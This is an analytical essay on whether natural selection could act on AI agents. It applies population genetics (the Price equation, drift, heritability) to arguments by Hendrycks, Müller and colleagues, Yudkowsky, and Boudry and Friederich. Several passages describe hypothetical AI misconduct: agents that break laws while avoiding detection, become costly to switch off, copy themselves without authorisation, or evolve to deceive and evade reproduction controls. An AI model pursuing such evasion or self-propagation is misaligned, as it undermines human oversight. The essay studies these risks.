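# Population size, generation time and heritability needed for natural selection among AI agents

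## What natural selection needs, and what would count as a population of AIs

In natural selection, inherited traits become more common in a population because they help their carriers reproduce. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, but it doesn't depend on DNA, and some writers now apply it to AI systems, which people (or the systems themselves) can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and think that such systems may soon emerge. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which the systems' own success in an open environment decides. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but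 hard to apply in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The obvious source for such thresholds is population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread and disappear.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions start from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (inheritance).

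The list is deliberately minimal. It doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. It also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals don't have to be alive, either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules and made occasional mistakes. With a chemical present that slowed copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1.

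In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith checks this list and several rivals for counterexamples. He points out that fitness itself need not be inherited, as long as the trait is. If tall parents have more children and height is inherited, the next generation is taller, even if height is no longer an advantage by then. A company that shuts down its worst agents changes the mix, but this is at most a fragment of natural selection until the survivors reproduce. Godfrey-Smith also requires that differences in the trait be partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. Without that requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, "different variants reproduce at different rates" could equally describe luck.

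Godfrey-Smith's definition of natural selection leaves out two requirements that a reader might expect, and both omissions matter for AI. Variation can be directed (designed by a person or learned by a system) instead of blind (arising without regard to whether it helps its carrier), though selection may then explain less of the result. Humans can also choose the parents, so the definition includes breeder scenarios.

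A population can have variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction while selection in it is too weak to notice. In Lewontin's example of strong selection, evening primrose pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other, and by his formula the frequency of the losing version drops tenfold in 2.3 generations. By the same formula, the tenfold drop takes 78 generations with an advantage of 3% and about 23,000 with an advantage of 0.01%. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) responded to the claim that limited resources and competing actors who pass on their characteristics are enough for selection pressure by asking how much pressure they produce.

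The selection coefficient, s, is the usual measure of one variant's proportional reproductive advantage over another per generation. A variant with s = 0.03 leaves 3% more offspring than its rival.

### The Price equation

To see how an advantage affects a population, one has to account for everything else that changes the population at the same time. George Price (1970) published the standard way of doing this, presenting it as a result about genes that would also apply to selection outside genetics.

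Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has trait value zᵢ, and leaves wᵢ offspring on average. (Fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce; in bookkeeping after the event, w is the number they actually left.) If w̄ is the average of w over the whole population, then the offspring of type i make up a share q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation. Call their average trait value z′ᵢ, which may differ from their parents'. The change in the population's average is Σq′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ. The derivation in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, amounts to adding and subtracting Σq′ᵢzᵢ, after which the change falls into two parts:

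Δz̄ = Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

In the more familiar statistical notation this is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term represents selection through the covariance Cov(w, z), which measures how much fitness and the trait vary together across the parents. The second term represents transmission, the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

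For example, a population has 1,000 agents, half with some trait (z = 1) and half without it (z = 0). Each carrier leaves 3 copies, each of the others leaves 1, and the parents are then switched off. The carriers leave 1,500 copies and the others 500, so selection alone would raise the trait's share from 0.50 to 0.75. But 10% of the carriers' offspring (150 agents) lose the trait in copying, which leaves 1,350 carriers out of 2,000, a share of 0.675. The Price equation gives the same result. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and the trait is 0.5, so the selection term is 0.5/2 = +0.25. The transmission term is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1)/2 = −0.075, so the total change is +0.175.

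If the same rates hold for another round, the share goes to about 0.78. After many rounds it settles at 0.85, where the losses exactly cancel the gains, so the trait never reaches fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that selection often pushes a trait one way while decay in transmission pushes it the other.

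Suppose the advantage is smaller, so that carriers leave 1.03 copies for every 1 the others leave, and 10% of carriers' offspring still lose the trait. Selection adds 0.007 to the trait's share of the population, but copying losses subtract 0.051, so the share falls from 0.50 to 0.457. The favoured trait is disappearing even though all of Lewontin's conditions hold.

The transmission term can be positive. In Frank's account, it covers everything the selection term leaves out, from copying errors to lightning strikes. For AI systems, the most important of these is probably deliberate modification. If engineers in the first example had built the trait into half of the non-carriers' 500 copies, the share would have ended at 0.80 instead of 0.675, and none of the extra rise would be due to selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the same split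 and contrasts AI with biology, where the transmission term usually lowers fitness because most mutations are harmful. An AI system that designs its successor makes large, strongly directed changes.

The equation is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, so some critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank accepts the label but defends using the equation. It separates the causes of a change that has already happened, but it can't forecast many generations ahead without added assumptions. The figure of 0.85 above, for example, assumed that the 3-to-1 advantage and the 10% loss would stay fixed.

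### Chance and heritability

The example also ignored chance. Some carriers fail to reproduce, and others do well, for reasons unrelated to the trait. Drift is the change in a variant's share caused by chance in who reproduces, and it matters more in small populations. If 100 offspring each draw their parent at random from a population in which half carry a variant, the variant's share will typically move up or down by about 5 percentage points in one generation. An advantage of s = 0.03 raises it by only 0.7 points. With a million offspring, the random movement shrinks to about 0.05 points, much less than the effect of the same advantage. Even then, a useful variant that starts in a single individual will usually die out by chance while it is still rare.

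To estimate drift, geneticists use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. Ne is often far below the head count. Suppose an operator wipes a fleet of a million agents every month and restarts it from ten of them. The random choice of those ten will shift the shares of variants about as much as it would in a population of ten, however many agents run between restarts.

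Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring inherit from their parents. One way to estimate it, and the one Godfrey-Smith prefers because it assumes nothing about genes, is to plot the offspring's trait against the parent's and take the slope of the best-fitting line. Plant and animal breeders use it in a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the average of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the offspring's average minus the same population average. Suppose agents make 50 attempts at a task on average before giving up, and the ones that get copied average 60. Then S is 10. If h² is 0.3, R is 3 and the next generation averages 53. If the persistent agents were more persistent only because they happened to get more interesting tasks, h² is 0 and the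 next generation averages 50 again, however strong the selection.

The breeder's equation is an approximation, and Godfrey-Smith reports a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which it fails. Twelve parents vary in a trait, those with more of it have more offspring, and heritability is 0.74. The selection differential, S, is about 0.11, so the equation predicts a rise of 0.08. The actual change is zero, because offspring also tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents. Heritability here is the slope of a line relating offspring to parents, and the slope doesn't reflect that bias. The Price equation includes both effects, +0.11 from selection and −0.11 from transmission.

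Heritability is easy to confuse with copy fidelity, the probability that an offspring's inherited material is an exact copy of its parent's. Heritability depends on how much the parents differ from one another as well as on the copying process, and the two measures can differ greatly for AI systems.

### What reproduces

Parents and offspring are easy to identify in bacteria, but they need to be defined for language models. A model's trained behaviour is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers in a file. The agent that acts in the world is a running program that has loaded those weights along with a prompt and often some memory of earlier work.

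Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to count AIs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what to count: the model; a particular piece of hardware running it; the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware; and the thread, which survives even when a conversation passes from one model to another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a scheme with six candidates, including the lineage, the character and the collective. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are concerned with whom to hold liable. They imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix an internet connection, ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen, and argue that the law should group AIs by shared goals.

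Natural selection needs only a cruder test of what counts as an individual. Anything passes if it gets copied and can differ from others of its kind in ways that its own copies keep. It doesn't need a mind or goals. It also doesn't need to change over time, because a file that never changes can still be a parent. So one of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model as the individual, that models don't change over time, doesn't apply here. At least four things could pass this test.

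The simplest candidate for a member of an AI population is the weight file. Copying the file to another machine counts as a birth, and the duplicate is the offspring. Digital copying has very high fidelity, so a population of duplicates has almost no new variation.

A fine-tuned derivative is a weight file that somebody has trained further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it starts from the other's weights and then undergoes more training, compression or merging. Sharing an architecture or code doesn't count. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines the resulting family tree, with a model trained from scratch at the root and exactly one parent for every other member. Merged models don't fit this definition because they have two or more parents. Many such trees exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning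 Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so the siblings must be departing from the parent in similar directions. This is good evidence of directed variation, but the study compared the models' tags and written descriptions (licence, language, task and so on), not their weights, and their behaviour could follow a different pattern.

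A running instance, with its prompt and memory, is a third candidate. What it passes on depends on what is copied, and Arbel and colleagues list the options: the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. If an agent keeps notes on what has worked and starts a new agent with those notes, the notes are hereditary material, and they can change at every step while the weights stay fixed.

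Last, an AI system may design its successor. Harris models this as a tree of programs. Each program has certain probabilities of proposing particular successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Here a birth is a whole development cycle, and a child may have little in common with its parent. If the two have nothing in common, no traits are inherited and natural selection can't act.

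These units reproduce on very different timescales. A new instance may need only the time it takes to start a program, while a designed successor needs as long as its development takes. Generation time, the average time between the creation of a parent and the creation of its offspring, can matter as much as the number of offspring. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, individuals of two types each split into two, but one type takes a day and the other takes two. After ten days, a single founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32.

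The number of individuals in a population also depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a company starts a million instances from one weight file. They get different tasks and behave differently, and some do so well that the company launches thousands more like them and closes the rest down. If z in the Price equation is any property of the weights, every instance has the same z, so its covariance with fitness is zero however unequally the instances reproduce. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is also zero, and the weights stay the same from one generation to the next. Inherited differences can still build up in prompts or stored memories if those are copied too, but with respect to the weights, the million instances are one variant.

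Counting lineages is better, where a lineage is an ancestor and all the copies and modified descendants that come from it. The relevant questions are how many lineages of AI systems carry different inherited material and reproduce independently, how quickly generations follow one another compared with the pace at which their surroundings change, and how faithfully copies keep whatever made their parents successful.

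## The case that AI systems already meet, or will soon meet, the conditions

Writers who expect natural selection to shape AI disagree about whether it has started. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes that modern AI systems already meet the conditions, because people can copy models, models differ, and people are more likely to reuse the ones that perform well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say only that systems meeting the conditions may soon emerge. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the conditions are easy to satisfy and that selection may become a dominant force in AI development.

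### How competition could supply the conditions

Hendrycks starts with the organisations that use AI. In his illustrative story, companies give agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies use "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. An agent with this weaker constraint has more options, so it tends to perform better, and rivals copy it. Companies also cut human checks to save time. With fewer people to notice violations, law-breaking agents can become common without anyone wanting them to.

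Hendrycks's argument rests on two claims. The first is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development. The second is that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Only the first claim depends on Lewontin's conditions, which Hendrycks discusses one by one.

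He expects variation because he thinks there will be many different agents rather than a single system that leaps ahead of everything else. His reasons are that many agents can work in parallel, different users want different specialists, and groups of varied models tend to make more accurate decisions than one model. The demand for specialists is a more convincing reason than parallel work. A company can run many instances of a single weight file in parallel, which adds no variation in the weights, but a bank and an army will probably want to modify the model they start from.

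Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention" and thinks AI easily meets this condition. Developers copy and customise models, and agents can imitate earlier agents. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments. He argues that any similarity between one version and the next is enough, since the Price equation doesn't require copying. Rapid progress doesn't prevent retention either, because each version only has to resemble the previous one.

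He is right about the equation, but the condition is so weak that it excludes almost nothing. His example is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, Chrome spread, and Microsoft moved to a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users certainly selected among browsers, but there were only a few serious competitors and engineers wrote every change, so it's hard to tell from the example how much of the improvement came from selection.

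On differential fitness, Hendrycks points out that people adopt and copy useful products more than useless ones. More worryingly, he argues that some traits help an agent spread without helping its user. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be expensive, the company will tend to keep the second. An agent that only appears useful may also spread if its users can't tell the difference.

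Hendrycks cites the move from chess programs with readable rules to deep learning, in which developers gave up transparency for performance, as evidence that competition can drive out properties people value. The history supports that point, but it is weaker evidence for natural selection in particular, because the developers chose the new method knowingly. He also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

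### From breeding to an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues put more weight on who controls reproduction. Most existing examples belong to their breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one such example, AutoML-Zero. Researchers decided what counted as success and evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and the programs rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

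The argument for the ecosystem scenario draws on Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Tierra shows that selection in software can happen without anyone choosing which programs survive, and that cheating can arise in very simple programs. It is weaker evidence of how close today's AI is to the same situation, since Ray built self-copying and random copying errors into Tierra from the start.

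Some researchers think parts of current AI research are moving closer to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on benchmarks. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing the next one. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that humans still set the benchmarks.

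Humans may not keep control of AI systems as they have of cattle. Breeders selected cattle for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers expect this to make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Control over copying is also dispersed. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so even if its developer selects for docility, an online platform may select for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the researchers say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Human choices count as selection either way on Godfrey-Smith's definition, so this part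 of the dispute is about which traits will spread.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders face another problem. As systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour (their "phenotype"), and behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports this point. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. Ten million tasks in use would produce ten failures on average.

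The most general argument is that an imperfect limit on reproduction favours variants that get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each system in a population makes ten copies and then stops, and a control removes 99% of the copies before they can reproduce. A variant that loses only 98% of its copies leaves twice as many survivors as its rivals, which gives it a very large selection coefficient of 1. If the control removed only half the copies, the same one-percentage-point improvement would give a coefficient of just 0.02, so tighter control selects more strongly for evasion.

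But tighter control also shrinks the population. In the example, an ordinary system leaves 0.1 surviving offspring on average and the variant leaves 0.2, so both die out. To grow, a variant would need more than 10% of its copies to survive. A population that starts with a million systems makes about 11 million copies before it goes extinct. If a variant evasive enough to grow turns up once in a billion copies, there is about a 1% chance that one appears. If it turns up once in a million copies, about eleven should appear. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if such variants are rare enough. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the researchers' conclusion that human control of AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". Complete control is safer than relying on an unknown rate, but the strength of selection alone doesn't show that it is necessary.

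In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, the authors acknowledged that known agents couldn't fully self-replicate and that humans still maintained the systems. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation. They add that this ability is not yet a consequence of evolution. It makes the ecosystem scenario possible, but if the copies are exact, there is still no variation for selection to act on.

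The April paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry replied that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in animals. Müller and colleagues agree, and say that AI may be only at the first steps. They drew the analogy because people knew the routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them.

### Why evolution might be faster than in biology

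Hendrycks argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, whereas several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. An 80-year life contains about 42 million minutes, so a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes and a billion would mean one every 2.5 seconds. A new instance can start that quickly, but training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, so these figures suit prompts and stored notes much better than the weights of large models.

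He also imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, but a modification isn't a generation. If an agent edits itself a thousand times before anyone decides whether to copy it, selection among agents has had one opportunity to act. Similarly, his comparison between processors and neurons, in which processors are a million to a billion times faster, is more relevant to how fast an AI could think than to how fast it could reproduce.

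Müller and colleagues argue that AI evolution could also achieve more in each generation. Organisms mostly can't use their genes to pass on what they learn, but an AI system can write an improvement into whatever its copies will inherit. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Developers can also move whole modules between systems, for instance as adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how a larger model behaves. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up a resistance gene from another species. Open Forum explains that a language model might also work out which function it lacks, search public code for it and build it in, rather than wait for a chance mutation.

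These are good reasons to expect rapid change, but it is less clear that they are reasons to expect strong selection. Learned and designed improvements both belong to the Price equation's transmission term. If every system improves itself equally well, the population can change very quickly without selection. In some models of AI evolution, designed change is the main force. Learning and design help selection when they make systems differ. When systems exchange modules, a popular module can spread through systems that have no recent common ancestor, and the lineage to follow is then the module's.

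Remmelt Ellen, who has written several posts on AI and evolution, objects to using biological rates as a guide at all. He argues that evolution happens wherever code has effects that influence whether the code persists, and he counts the physical configuration of hardware as code. He is responding to friends in technical safety research who consider evolution a dumb, slow algorithm that took about four billion years to produce humans. Ellen replies that evolution isn't an algorithm that an engineer can swap for a better one.

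Ellen thinks the process has sped up as information moved from molecules into brains, speech, print and computers. A human generation takes about two decades, and bacteria have to pass DNA to nearby cells. Software can cross the planet in seconds and run the same way on any standard machine, though new hardware might take days to produce. He agrees with sceptics that computers easily correct random copying errors, and expects new variants to come mostly from learning and computation.

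An AI agent can be transferred over a network in seconds, which is a fair objection to the assumption that AI evolution must take millions of years. But transfer time is only a lower limit on generation time. If customers need a month to find out which of two agents does better work, their choices can't select between the agents any faster than that.

One reader suggested to Ellen that selection on very capable AIs might be too weak to have a measurable effect before the sun dies. He offered the 3.4 billion years that led to humans and their technology as an initial upper bound, and said he couldn't calculate actual rates. The bound doesn't work because, if biological rates are no guide to AI, they don't guarantee that AI evolution will be at least as fast as biological evolution.

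### Direction without size

The arguments contain few of the quantities that a population geneticist would ask for.

| | Population size | Generation time | Heritability or copy fidelity | Selection coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Many agents, no figure | Minutes or less; millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime | Anything above zero | No figure |
| Müller and colleagues, July reply | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
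| Ellen | No figure | Days to reproduce hardware, seconds to transfer code | Computers correct random errors; no figure | No figure |

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues defend acting without such figures by invoking the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They recommend "restrained confidence" about timescales, but they find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. The agreement is weak evidence about timing, especially as they draw on his argument. Precaution may well justify acting early, but it doesn't identify the systems that need controls, which is why Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds.

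The missing numbers matter because Lewontin's three minimal conditions don't determine how strongly a population responds to selection. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, they require only that h² is above zero and S isn't zero, so the response R has the same sign as S but can be any size. The conditions hold in the earlier example of persistent agents, where the average rose by 3 attempts in a generation. They would also hold if S were 0.1 and h² were 0.01, but the average would then rise by 0.001 attempts per generation and take a thousand generations to rise by one.

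Hendrycks does cite a result about the size of selection's effect, Fisher's fundamental theorem. In his statement of it, the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation. Only inherited variation in fitness counts. If a population is divided equally between agents that leave 3 copies and agents that leave 1, and inheritance is perfect, average fitness rises by 25% in a generation. If the numbers are 1.03 and 1, it rises by about 0.02%. Whether selection could dominate AI development depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and on how the resulting change compares with the changes developers make on purpose.

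Hendrycks's best reply would be that small effects add up. At 42 minutes per generation, a thousand generations take 29 days, so even the slow response of 0.001 attempts per generation would add one attempt a month if circumstances kept favouring persistence. But copying losses add up at the same pace. If they outweigh the advantage, as in the earlier 3% example, shorter generations only make the trait disappear sooner.

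## The case that the conditions are demanding and mostly unmet

In 2007 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much stricter conditions than Lewontin's. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is about when selection can produce complex adaptations, meaning features with many parts that work together, such as an eye. Yudkowsky requires all of the following:

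- The things in question copy themselves.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics keep going together with successful reproduction.
- Distant descendants, and not only children, inherit those characteristics accurately.
- Newly created individuals often make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
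- All of this stays true for many rounds.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection were only variation, unequal reproduction and some inheritance. Most of the conditions Yudkowsky adds concern persistence. A complex adaptation can evolve only if one improvement becomes common and stays common long enough for another to build on it.

### Corporations and nanodevices

Yudkowsky's first case is the corporation. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies. But a company gets much of its personality from a few executives, and a chief executive can't be copied into a new company. Yudkowsky argues that if a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations, because the effects of any earlier selection have been lost.

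Imperfect inheritance limits how far selection can move a trait. Suppose selection adds one unit to a trait in every generation, and spin-offs keep half of their parents' difference from the original average. The spin-offs' trait never rises more than one unit above its starting point, however many generations pass. If they keep 99%, the limit is 99 units.

Companies have also had very little time to evolve. Yudkowsky thinks that even if they copied themselves as accurately as DNA does, they would be at most ten generations into the equivalent of life's earliest stage.

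He accepts that markets select. Incompetent companies fail, so the surviving ones are more competent on average. Long-burning stars are over-represented in the night sky for the same reason, but that doesn't make future stars burn longer. He compares the contributions of design and selection in bits, where one bit chooses between two equally likely options. A market in which one company in eight survives supplies three bits per round, while people supply the hundreds or thousands of bits needed to specify how a company works. The same calculation applies to a market that drops seven of every eight AI models.

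In the comments, one reader cited Eric Beinhocker's argument that the unit to follow is the business plan, not the company. Another doubted that plans copy well, since people understand the same idea differently. That doubt applies less to AI agents that pass on written prompts, because a prompt copies exactly.

The second case, self-copying molecular machines, has the opposite problem. Such nanodevices could copy their instructions accurately for thousands of generations, and their designers could encrypt the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles everything. A damaged copy would then be useless instead of slightly different, so there would be almost no variation among working copies for selection to act on.

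Yudkowsky does consider errors outside the instructions. A robot arm that is missing a carbon atom might build arms with the same atom missing. He imagines that this lets the device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, which gives a selection coefficient of about 0.000000007. If one device weighs a trillionth of a gram, its descendants reach the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, or a day and a half. By then the faster variant has gained less than one part in a million on its rivals. After that, devices can reproduce only when existing ones break down and free up material. Yudkowsky thinks diamond devices would last so long that less than one more generation would pass before the Sun died.

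The point about copying applies well to AI. An operator can compute a checksum, a short number that changes if the file changes, and reject any weight file that contains an error. A reader suggested something similar for nanodevices. Another warned that locked instructions are a competitive handicap because they keep a device from adapting to new threats. A checksum also doesn't prevent deliberate changes, such as fine-tuning.

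The point about resources applies poorly to AI agents. Operators routinely shut down instances and start new ones on the same chips, so an AI population can go through many generations on a fixed amount of hardware, as long as the new instances are copies or modifications of the old ones.

### What one step of selection can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in the comments to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He allowed that the conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that selection can have important results without producing such structures. Suppose that nanodevices copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one device's offspring without a working circuit, they and their descendants keep copying themselves after the others stop. At 1,000 seconds per copy, there would be a trillion of them in about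 11 hours.

"One step" here means one inherited change. The mutant's descendants still have to multiply for 40 generations to reach a trillion, but they don't need a second improvement. How fast a variant spreads depends on the size of its advantage. A variant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals can go from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations, while a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,400. Bostrom's other example is a rare type of space coloniser that burns resources to travel faster. It could dominate the frontier without becoming more complex.

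This limits what one can conclude from Yudkowsky's list but doesn't refute him, since the list was for complex adaptations. A stop mechanism is also particularly easy to break by accident, because there are many more ways to break a circuit than to build one. Tom Ray, the designer of Tierra, makes the related point in *Complex Structures* that evolution often produces simpler forms, such as his parasitic programs.

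Predictions about AI differ in which sort of selection they need:

| Prediction | What selection has to do | Successive changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the constraint "don't get caught breaking the law" displace agents that obey the law | Spread a variant that somebody has already written | One |
| Agents that are expensive to switch off become common | Spread a property that some products already have | One |
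| A self-copying agent with a faulty limit fills the machines it can reach | Spread a defect | One |
| Self-copying agents keep getting past new defences | Add a new means of evasion after each response | Many |
| Honest agents turn into skilled deceivers through selection alone | Build up the skill in small steps, without developers reversing it | Many |
| Systems with no drive to survive acquire a general one through blind selection | Build a new disposition that works in many situations | Many |

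Even a single useful change can fail to spread. Yudkowsky gives a new mutation with a 3% advantage a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population. But several of Hendrycks's most worrying examples, including the first two in the table, need only one change, so Yudkowsky's conditions only weakly rebut them. The conditions are a much stronger argument against the idea that competition will give AI systems the drives of animals.

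### How Darwinian is a population?

Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives ten examples of things that evolve in the minimal sense. One is legal systems, which differ in their rules and which people pass on through education and practice. The fairer and more efficient ones tend to survive. It is reasonable to put AI agents on the same list, but doing so doesn't help much in predicting what the agents will be like.

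In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich ask how Darwinian a population is. They use the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations along several dimensions. Paradigm cases score well on most of these dimensions, while marginal cases meet the minimal definition of a Darwinian population only weakly or partially.

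Paradigm cases of natural selection have plenty of variation, and their copying is accurate but not perfect. It isn't clear where the variation will come from for AI. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether AI "mutations" will be copying errors or designers' changes, or whether they will be small or large.

Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which means how much an individual's success changes when its inherited material changes slightly. A population can improve step by step if most small changes make a small difference, but it tends to get stuck if most of them are disastrous. Neural networks probably have smoother landscapes than ordinary software, because a slight change to the weights usually has a slight effect on behaviour, while one wrong character can stop a conventional program from running.

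Godfrey-Smith also asks how much differences in reproduction depend on an individual's own features. If a model spreads because its owner has a contract to install it on every one of a brand's phones, the model's traits explain little of its success.

The remaining dimension in the list is reproductive specialisation. In most animals, only the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm leave descendants in the next generation, while the rest of the body supports them and dies. An AI company has a similar arrangement if it starts every instance from one weight file and nothing an instance learns gets back into the file. The weight files then look like a paradigm case on this dimension, though there are far fewer of them than running instances.

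Boudry and Friederich give several marginal cases of natural selection. Slime moulds lack a clear division between reproductive and other cells. Empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations. Of these cases, the viruses are the most similar to AI agents that make exact copies of themselves.

Boudry and Friederich also think natural selection "loses traction" as family trees become tangled by horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between individuals that aren't parent and child. Such transmission is common in AI because developers constantly borrow from one another. The claim seems too strong, though, since natural selection still works on bacteria, which the two philosophers acknowledge also exchange genes.

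Boudry and Friederich think the most important consideration is direction by intelligent agents. People can direct variation by designing changes, and selection by choosing what to keep. They think the choosing matters more. Even if the changes were random, a selector with foresight would make "all the difference" to which traits spread.

The scale shows where an AI population differs from a population of animals, but it doesn't measure how much selection will change either. Boudry and Friederich don't put a number on any dimension for AI or explain how to combine the dimensions. A population far from the paradigm can still change quickly. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the same response R whether a farmer or a drought produced the selection differential S. Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing procedures, but regulators would need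 values and cut-offs that the scale doesn't supply.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because new models such as GPT-5 come from people's decisions about what to develop and release, not from competition between earlier models in the wild.

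The two philosophers' main objection to Hendrycks is that he changes definitions halfway through. He uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but then predicts the selfishness expected from blind selection. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet for many breeds people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and the resulting dogs were meek and obedient. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them. The two philosophers acknowledge that domesticated AI systems therefore aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible.

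One objection is that competition may force developers to select for traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under economic competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This is good evidence that markets can select for safety, but the conditions were favourable because plane crashes are widely publicised and regulators know which failures to look for. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its workings are harder to understand.

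They point out that breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is fair but not wholly comforting. In one of their own examples, attempts to breed new potatoes often produced poisonous ones, which shows that breeders who judge by appearance can get traits they didn't choose.

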